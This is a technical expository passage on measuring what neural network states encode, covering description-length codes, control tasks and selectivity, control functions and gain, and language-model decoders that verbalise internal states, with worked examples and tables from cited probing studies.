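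A *variational code* is shorter because Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Training then produces another distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact values matter and broad for the rest. Alice draws a set of weights $\theta$ from $\beta$ and sends it with a code based on $\alpha$, which takes $-\log_2 \alpha(\theta)$ bits plus a term for rounding. To make the draw she needs about $-\log_2 \beta(\theta)$ random bits plus the same rounding term, and for these she can use part of some other message that she wants to send anyway. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat the training, find $\beta$ and work out which bits she used. Alice has therefore sent those bits for free and can deduct them. On average, this leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\beta$ from $\alpha$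 as the cost of the weights, and the total is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 f_\theta[r_i](t_i)\Big].$$

If $\alpha$ for a single weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ is uniform over an eighth of that range, encoding the weight takes 3 bits. If $\beta$ is uniform over a thousandth of the range, it takes about 10. If $\beta$ is uniform over the whole range, it takes none, and the probe can do without the weight. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight. The result still depends on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

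In an *online code*, also called a prequential code, Alice never sends the weights at all. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point, the training algorithm and a division of the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block at the flat rate. Both of them then train a probe on it, and because they follow the same procedure they get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. If block $j$ ends at label $n_j$, $\theta_j$ are the weights after training on the first $n_j$ labels, and there are $S$ blocks, the total is

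$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}} -\log_2 f_{\theta_j}[r_i](t_i).$$

Voita and Titov made the first block a thousandth of the data. Each later block roughly doubled the amount sent so far, and the eleventh block completed the dataset.

In an invented example, Alice has 1,000 binary labels, so the flat rate is 1 bit per label. In one case the labels are real. In the other, a coin toss determines each word type's label, so the probe can do better than the flat rate only by memorising the labels of repeated words.

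| Labels sent | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Random: bits per label | Random: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.80 | 480 |
| **All** | | **330** | | **870** |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 labels fits them at 0.15 bits each, whether the labels are real or random. The two tasks then have the same final fit but differ in how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov treat the online code length minus the final probe's total loss as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. That is 330 − 150 = 180 bits for the real labels and 870 − 150 = 720 bits for the random ones.

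That subtraction was originally a heuristic, because the online code encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, given the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. This gives only an upper bound on that average description length, and many probes, especially linear ones, do not fit their training labels closely enough for the result to apply.

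### Part of speech against random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, which has two layers above its word vectors. The labels were the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. The probe was a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They ran the same probe on a control task, in which each word type gets a random tag. Code lengths are in kilobits.

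| | Accuracy: real / random | Variational code: real / random | Online code: real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe cannot distinguish the noun "love" from the verb. The random tags have no such ambiguity because they depend only on the word type. Yet they need a variational code about 1.6 times as long, which shows that the probe had to acquire much more information to reproduce them. Accuracy alone misses this difference and would suggest that layer 0 encodes an arbitrary labelling better than it encodes grammar.

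The variational method that Voita and Titov used also removes units the probe does not need, so they could inspect the remaining ones. The probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| | Inputs and hidden units kept, real tags | Inputs and hidden units kept, random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| Layer 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| Layer 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

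The probe for random tags keeps roughly seven times as many weights as the probe for real tags at every layer, counting the connections between these units and the 45 outputs. At layer 0, the probe for random tags keeps about 127,000 weights and the probe for real tags keeps about 17,000.

Comparing layers is harder. For real tags, layer 0 has the smallest pruned probe of the three layers but the longest code, mainly because word identity leaves some tags unpredictable and Alice needs more bits to send the labels. The random tags also have a long code at layer 1, but a much larger share of it describes the probe. Researchers therefore need to report the code lengths for the labels and the probe separately, because they can't tell from the total whether the information is missing from the state or present in a form that is hard to extract.

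Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on random tags. The other two had only 50 units per layer, presumably too few to memorise as many words. The real tags had the shorter code with all ten probes, though the size of the gap varied. Their online code ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits, while the code for random tags ranged from 275 to 438. The experiment shows that the comparison doesn't require a search for the right width. It doesn't show that description length is independent of the decoder class, because all ten probes were nonlinear networks with the same training algorithm and data.

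Random starting points affect comparisons of code length less than comparisons of accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one starting point (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and less accurate with another (97.38 against 97.48). The code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different over five starting points.

Voita and Titov were surprised that the variational and online codes agreed, because Blier and Ollivier, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), had found that variational codes compressed image labels far worse than online codes did. Voita and Titov suggest that Blier and Ollivier's choice of variational method may explain the difference. Both codes give only upper bounds on the shortest description, so a long code may reflect a poor compression method instead of a weak regularity in the states.

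The online code is the easier of the two to apply, since it needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether explanations that highlight words in a prompt reveal where a model's answer came from. They reported the code length alongside mutual information because mutual information does not penalize complexity and their estimates of it were liable to overfit.

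### The answer depends on the amount of data

The main technical objection to code length is that it is a total over a particular number of labels. When there are few labels, most of the code length comes from learning the decoder. As the number of labels $n$ grows, that share becomes negligible, and the online code length divided by $n$ approaches the loss of the best decoder that training can find. In the limit, comparing code lengths per label is the same as comparing usable information.

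*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows how the ranking of two representations can reverse as $n$ grows. Suppose each input is a string of random bits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. This is the XOR problem of the previous section with more bits. One representation is the label itself with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string.

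Suppose the string has 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong one time in ten. A probe calibrated to this error rate needs 0.47 bits to encode each label from the noisy representation, however much data it receives. On the raw string, a probe that can solve systems of linear equations needs about 1 bit per label until it has received 100 independent strings. Those strings and their labels determine the hidden subset, so the probe needs no bits for later labels.

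| Labels | Noisy label: code length | Raw string: code length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 bits | about 100 bits |
| 213 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 100 bits |

The crossing point follows from a general formula. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) write the expected total code length as a fixed length for the model plus $N$ times its average loss. A more complex model gives the shorter total once $N$ exceeds its extra fixed length divided by its reduction in loss per label, here 100/0.47, or about 213. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label. As the training data increased, the networks came to rely on different features, in the order predicted from the code lengths.

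The reversal also happens with real language data. With 461 labelled words, Whitney and colleagues found that layer 0 of ELMo had the shortest code for part of speech, 12 per cent shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76 per cent longer. If the shortest code determined which layer represents part of speech, then labelling more words would change the answer without any change to ELMo.

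Their remedy is to fix how good the decoder must be, rather than how much data it receives. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss, on new data, of a probe trained on $i$ labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the *surplus description length* is the total loss above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

In the invented example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the real labels have a surplus of 80 + 30 + 20 + 0 = 130 bits. If the loss stays at 0.2, another 9,000 labels would raise the online code from 330 bits to 2,130 but leave the surplus at 130. The random labels have a surplus of 670 bits so far, but their loss is still above the tolerance, so 670 is only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure can give a lower bound when there is too little data for a verdict. On ELMo, with a tolerance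 of 0.1, the small sample gave only lower bounds. The large sample gave about 2,765 bits for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Layer 0's loss was still above the tolerance, so its surplus is known only to be more than 40,000 bits.

This removes the dependence on sample size, but the researcher now has to choose $\varepsilon$, and that choice can also reverse a ranking. In the parity example, a tolerance of 0.1 bits makes the raw string far better, because a probe on the noisy label never reaches the target loss, so its surplus is infinite. At a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label has no surplus, while the raw string has about 50 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. That is a sensible convention for comparing representations, but it bases $\varepsilon$ on an outside model rather than on the network under study. They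 also acknowledge that the result depends on the probe's architecture and training algorithm.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the tolerance with the final model's measured loss on held-out data. Their *excess description length* is the length of the online code minus $n$ times that loss. They designed it to measure how much generalisable information a language model absorbs during fine-tuning, and it is less suited to probing. The excess is near zero when every label is an independent coin toss, because the model learns nothing that helps on new data, but it is also near zero when the probe picks up a property almost at once. In the invented example, if the final held-out losses were 0.2 bits for the real labels and 0.75 for the random ones, the excesses would be similar, at 130 and 120 bits. Anyone using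 the measure on internal states would therefore have to report the held-out loss as well.

### Information for someone with limited data

Instead of adding up the whole learning curve, one can ask how useful the states are after a given number of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, model the probe as an agent that starts with a prior over its weights and updates it on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled states. Their *Bayesian mutual information* is

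$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N),$$

where each term is the agent's average log loss on new cases, first without the state and then with it. As $N$ grows, the quantity converges under standard conditions to mutual information if the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution, and otherwise to the usable information of the corresponding decoder class. At small $N$ it can be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell probed for the grammatical relation between pairs of words in English, BERT's states made predictions worse than ignoring the states did when data was scarce, because the probe overfitted their many dimensions. The simpler fastText vectors were helpful from the start.

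Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure, Bayesian mutual information, because it settles at a finite value, whereas description length grows without limit. They argue that surplus description length also grows without limit if its baseline is the true conditional entropy, a case in which Whitney and colleagues had described the total as bounded. A coin with unknown bias supports their argument, because learning the bias from $n$ tosses adds about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits to the description length, by a result that Grünwald and Roos review. Setting the baseline above the true entropy avoids the problem, because the surplus stops growing once the loss falls below the baseline. Bayesian mutual information still varies with the number of training examples $N$, so it is best to report the whole curve, which is more informative about representation than any single point on it. If the curves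 for two states cross, neither state is easier to decode at every $N$.

### Structure and remainder

All these measures treat difficulty mainly as a matter of data. An observer can also run out of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, return to the two-part code and restrict it to programs that finish within a fixed time $\tau$. Here $R$ stands for a whole dataset of states and $T$ for all its labels. Among the programs $P$ that meet the time limit, let $P^*$ be the one that minimises

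$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(T \mid R)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity* of the labels given the states, short for "epistemic complexity". The remaining term, the cost of the labels once the program is known, is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

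The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the length of the seed, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, an $n$-bit output has a time-bounded entropy (random content) of almost $n$ bits and an epiplexity (learnable structure) close to a small constant.

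They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a simple rule updates step by step. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly, and time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run.

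Splitting the total code length into epiplexity and time-bounded entropy helps with probing because it distinguishes a property that looks random given the state from one that a long program could predict, even when the totals are the same. But the structure that epiplexity measures need not be meaningful. In a control task, storing the random tag of a common word takes a few bits and saves a few bits each time the word comes up, so the best program would contain a long table of arbitrary tags. The whole table would count as epiplexity. High epiplexity is therefore not evidence of representation. A property that the network has made easy to decode should have low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy.

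Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for limiting only the time needed to run a decoder, not the time needed to find it. Their own estimates include both, because the program they consider reconstructs the network's weights by repeating its training. Their formal definition, however, leaves out the time needed to find the program. If the same key encrypted every message in a dataset, a short, fast program could contain the key, and the definition would select that program even if no feasible training could discover it.

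One of these estimates is the area between the learning curve and its final value. Voita and Titov used the same subtraction to estimate a probe's description length. Finzi and colleagues warn that this is not rigorous, since the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. Their stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify the samples. It usually gives values several times smaller and takes two to ten times as long, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

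More computing time usually reveals more structure and leaves less apparent randomness, but it can also reduce the amount of structure measured. In a further experiment with rule 54, models with limited computing time did best by predicting the final row directly, and their epiplexity rose as the limit was raised. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning how patterns in the automaton travel and collide. Above a certain limit, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short rule itself. The data had not changed, so a claim about how much structure the labels have, given the states, must specify how long the decoder may run.

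## Is the probe reading the state or learning the task itself?

Description length measures how much a probe has to learn. An older and simpler check trains the same probe on a task that the network cannot have learned, and measures how well it does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a probe's high accuracy has two possible explanations. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the network may have arranged its states by part of speech, or the probe may have learned parts of speech from its own training labels, using the states only to tell words apart.

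### Arbitrary labels for every word

A control task has the same inputs and set of labels as the real task but changes which label goes with which word. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each word type, in proportion to how common the tags are, and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Love" might always be labeled a preposition, for example. They call the fixed label per word type the task's *structure* and the random draw its *randomness*. The task needs randomness because the network might already have learned a non-random pattern. It also needs structure, since otherwise the training sentences wouldn't help with new ones and every probe could only guess.

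A probe can therefore do well on the control task only by identifying each word from its state and memorizing that word's tag. Its accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

The second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the head of "dog" is "barked". The control for this task gives every word type one of three arbitrary rules: its head is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last.

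Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These results are for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent. The simplest probe is linear for tags and bilinear for heads. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their two states through a matrix of weights.

| Probe | Tags: real / control | Selectivity | Heads: real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
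| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra capacity barely helps on the real task, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo. The choice is harder for predicting heads, because hidden layers improve accuracy on the real task by three to five points but also lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a less selective probe to find it. The two selectivity columns are not comparable, because remembering one of three rules is much easier than remembering one of 45 tags.

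Most probes were far larger than they needed to be. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real tags fell only to 97.2, while accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not help. The 1,000-unit probe trained with dropout still scored 93.4 on the random tags.

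### Linear probes memorise too

Researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to memorise anything, yet this one gave the right random tag to 71 per cent of words. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how that is possible. Take $N$ points in $D$ dimensions, in general position, so that any $D$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^N$ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a linear classifier can produce is

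$$C(N,D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The classifier here has no constant term; adding one is equivalent to adding a dimension.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling that the classifier can produce for the first $N$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because tilting that boundary slightly then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for $C(N,D-1)$ labellings, and

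$$C(N+1,D) = C(N,D) + C(N,D-1).$$

A single point can have either label, so $C(1,D)=2$, and the formula follows. For the four states in the XOR example, with two coordinates and a constant term, it gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings, all except XOR and its opposite.

If there are no more points than dimensions, the classifier can produce every labelling. With twice as many points as dimensions, it can produce exactly half of them, and when $D$ is large, the fraction falls abruptly from nearly all to nearly none around that point. Each ELMo state has 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term has $D = 1{,}025$. If every word type were a single point, the probe could fit any two-way labelling of 1,025 types and more than 99.9 per cent of the labellings of 1,900 types, but fewer than one in a thousand of the labellings of 2,200 types.

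With 45 tags instead of two labels, the guarantee for the first 1,025 types still holds, since a linear function can take any values at that many independent points. A treebank contains tens of thousands of word types, too many to fit in this way, but a small number of very common words make up most of the running text, so a probe that fits those will be right most of the time. This is only a rough account of the 71 per cent, because in ELMo's first layer a word's vector varies with its context, so each type has many points instead of one. Still, it shows that a linear probe's capacity to memorise grows with the width of the network. Many current language models have states of several thousand numbers, so a linear probe on one of them could memorise several thousand words.

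### A reversed ranking of layers

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare ELMo's layers. They included an untrained network that combines ELMo's context-free word vectors at random, without having learned anything about context. These are the results for part of speech:

| States | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
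| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Part-of-speech probes are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, where they do about as well as on an untrained network, but their selectivity is highest on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 can make more use of word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, because that layer is closer to the word vectors. The ranking also reverses for heads with the one-hidden-layer probe, but not with the bilinear probe, which has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

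Layer 2's higher selectivity is good evidence that the linear probe relied less on word identity there, but not that the layer encodes part of speech better. The probe's control accuracy on layer 2 is 65.2 (96.6 minus 31.4), six points lower than on layer 1, and its accuracy on real tags is also lower, by 0.6. So layer 2 is more selective only because random tags are harder to memorise from it. Two measures from earlier sections still favour layer 1. It has the shorter code for the real tags, and when Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues supplied word identity to both probes, the gap between the layers halved but did not reverse.

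### The case for bigger probes

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the question in this section's title as a false dichotomy. If the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, a probe $f$ with an average log loss of $H_f(T \mid R)$ establishes that

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_f(T \mid R),$$

and a better probe gives a tighter bound. A probe with a million weights may have had to learn a great deal, but on new sentences it can beat the label frequencies only if the states really do carry information about the labels. On this view, learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing, and researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

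Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks work. These tasks give every word type a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes part of speech interesting. The best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. If 3 per cent of test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 87 per cent of them, the table is right 97.4 per cent of the time. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising words. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well, because knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

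The probe with a hidden layer often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, though the annotators had tagged them as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining two separate features, plural and proper, in a way ELMo did not, and so gave a less faithful picture of ELMo's states than a more selective probe would. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so relying on the simpler one is more likely to mislead researchers about what the states contain.

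### Control functions and gain

As an alternative to random labels, Pimentel and colleagues proposed to keep the real labels and remove information from the states. A *control function* $c$ does the removing. Theirs identifies the word to which a state belongs and returns a fixed vector for that word, discarding the context. The *gain* is the information that disappears:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

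By the data-processing inequality, the gain is never negative. Researchers can only estimate it, by training one probe on the states and another on the fixed vectors and subtracting the first loss from the second. If $\mathrm{KL}_R$ and $\mathrm{KL}_c$ are the average divergences of the two probes from the true distributions, then

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_c - \mathrm{KL}_R.$$

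The estimate is negative if the probe on the states falls short of its ideal by much more than the other probe does.

Pimentel and colleagues tried two kinds of fixed vector. One was fastText, and the other was a vector for each word that starts out random and that the probe adjusts as it trains. This table gives the uncertainty about part of speech, in bits, that remained in each case, with the languages in order of how many training words they had:

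| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Word identity | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
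| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |

Pimentel and colleagues attributed the six negative values to limited training data. The three languages with the most data all have positive gains, which is consistent with that explanation, but Marathi, which has the least data, also has a positive gain.

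The column for word identity contains a larger violation of the inequality. A word determines its fastText vector, so word identity must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the vector does. Yet in all eleven languages the probe's uncertainty was higher given word identity than given the vector, and in Turkish it was nearly four times as high. This is probably because fastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, so a new word with a familiar ending gets a useful vector, while the probe's own vector for a new word is still random. Each estimate came from the best of fifty probes, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible, but the estimates still ranked the three inputs by how easy they were to learn from.

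The type of grammatical relation between a word and its head depends more on context, and all the gains over fastText on this task were positive. They ranged from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English, or about 12 per cent of the total uncertainty in English. Pimentel and colleagues took the small gains for part of speech as a sign that words are mostly unambiguous and that the task is a poor test of a contextual model.

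Pimentel and colleagues' argument for bigger probes is sound if the goal is to measure mutual information. But by their own theorem, a perfect probe would measure the same gain in BERT as in a random network that preserves the sentence. Hewitt and Liang wanted to learn something about the network, which requires some notion of how accessible the information is. Pimentel and colleagues concede this when they call for a definition of ease of extraction, and they suggest that simple probes may help show whether later parts of a system could easily use the information. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what probing should measure, rather than which probe is best. Selectivity may still be a poor measure of ease, as the next experiment suggests.

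### A probe that two controls rank differently

In principle, a probe should do badly both on random labels and on a random network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a probe that passes one of these tests and fails the other. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, a sentence followed by one word from it, and had it predict a special symbol for that word's part of speech as the next token. They trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text. They compared this with two ordinary probes on GPT-2's states, one linear and one with hidden layers, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

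| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real / control | Random GPT-2: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 / 74.48 | 13.14 / 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 / 69.58 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 / 48.75 | 38.84 / 35.76 |

The prompt is the worst of the three by selectivity (19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8) but easily the best by the difference between the trained and the random network (81 points against 46 and 51). On the random network, it barely beats always giving the most common tag, which scores 12.58.

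Li, Cotterell and Sachan traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels can come only from the probe. The network doesn't encode the random labels, but the probe also has to identify the word, and a trained network can make that much easier. The prompt's accuracy on the control task falls from 74.48 to 7.66 when the network's weights are random, although the prefix has the same size and is trained the same way. A control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify the word, as in the comparison of ELMo's layers.

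The prompt also differs from an ordinary probe, which reads frozen states, because the prefix changes the states that GPT-2 computes. In effect, the network's own layers do the decoding. The prompt is therefore better at showing what the network can do when prompted than what a state contained beforehand.

### Controls for a particular confound

Random labels for word types are a suitable control when a probe may have memorised words, but other shortcuts need other controls. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the internal state at each step of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. Only some states led the model to the correct answer. Mehrafarin and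 Konstas then used a linear probe to predict, from the state alone, whether inserting it would work.

Insertions work more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position and nothing about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. In one, they gave every state at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between a state and its own outcome.

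They measured performance by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe reached 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.62 for the first control and 0.55 for the second. On Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. The real probe beat the shuffled control on every task with both models, but on one task about causal judgements, Qwen's probe reached only 0.52, no better than the position control.

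These results rule out position as the main explanation, which ordinary control tasks could not have done. But the probe could still be recognising easy questions, on which more insertions probably succeed. Both controls also remove differences between questions, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would outperform them too. Shuffling labels among the states of a single question would test for this.

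### Decoders that answer in words

The most capable decoders are now language models. They take internal states from a *target* model and describe them in words or answer questions about them. Such a decoder has billions of weights and has already learned, from ordinary text, much of what people might ask it about.

Random labels do little to expose that knowledge. Suppose a state comes from a text about the United States, and the question is what currency the country uses. A decoder that recovers only the country's name from the state can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge. It would fail if an experimenter reassigned currencies at random, so its selectivity would be high even though the target model supplied only the name. Description length has the same weakness if Alice and Bob both have the language model beforehand, because its knowledge then adds nothing to the length of the message.

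*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two methods of decoding a model's internal states into words reveal anything beyond the input text. Patchscopes inserts a state into an ordinary language model and has it complete a prompt. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the decoder to answer questions about states. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and the question, without the states. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT each answered 64 per cent correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher than both methods. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a decoder has found anything in the states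 beyond the input text.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the states and passed only the reconstruction to a language model. This did about as well as LIT or better on four of the six kinds of fact. A decoder could therefore feasibly be recovering the text first and then answering from its own knowledge, an explanation often called *text inversion*.

To test for more than text inversion, researchers need facts that the target knows and the decoder does not. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people, then gave them inputs that mentioned a person without stating the fact being tested. In one version, a person's name was a clue to their country. In another, they shuffled the facts, and in a third, they made up the facts as well as the people. LIT's accuracy on country of origin was 72 per cent in the first version, 3 per cent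 in the second and zero in the third. When the decoder was given states from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than those the target had learned.

They also tried the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the decoder but not to the target. A faithful decoder should not have been able to produce them. Instead, the two methods gave the "correct" answer between 12 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possible values, but the target had never seen that list.

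This experiment is roughly the reverse of a control task. Hewitt and Liang used labels that the network could not have encoded and looked for a probe that failed to predict them. Here the researchers looked for a decoder that succeeds on arbitrary facts when the target encodes them and fails when it does not, but neither of the methods they tested met this standard.

Later decoders do better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after a state. To insert a target state $v$, they add it to the decoder's own state $h$ at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

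$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With openly available models, these decoders correctly answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions on a version of the fictional biographies with shuffled facts, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained decoder. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues also tested target models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The decoder could not have got these answers from the input text or general knowledge, because the facts existed only in the target's weights, and it had never trained on states from a model with such secrets. It was still wrong most of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it will often answer even when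 its confidence is low.

The cleanest control keeps the text and the decoder the same and changes only the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. At positions where all three had processed identical text, the decoder named the copy's secret word between 12 and 25 per cent of the time. A decoder that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answers for all three.

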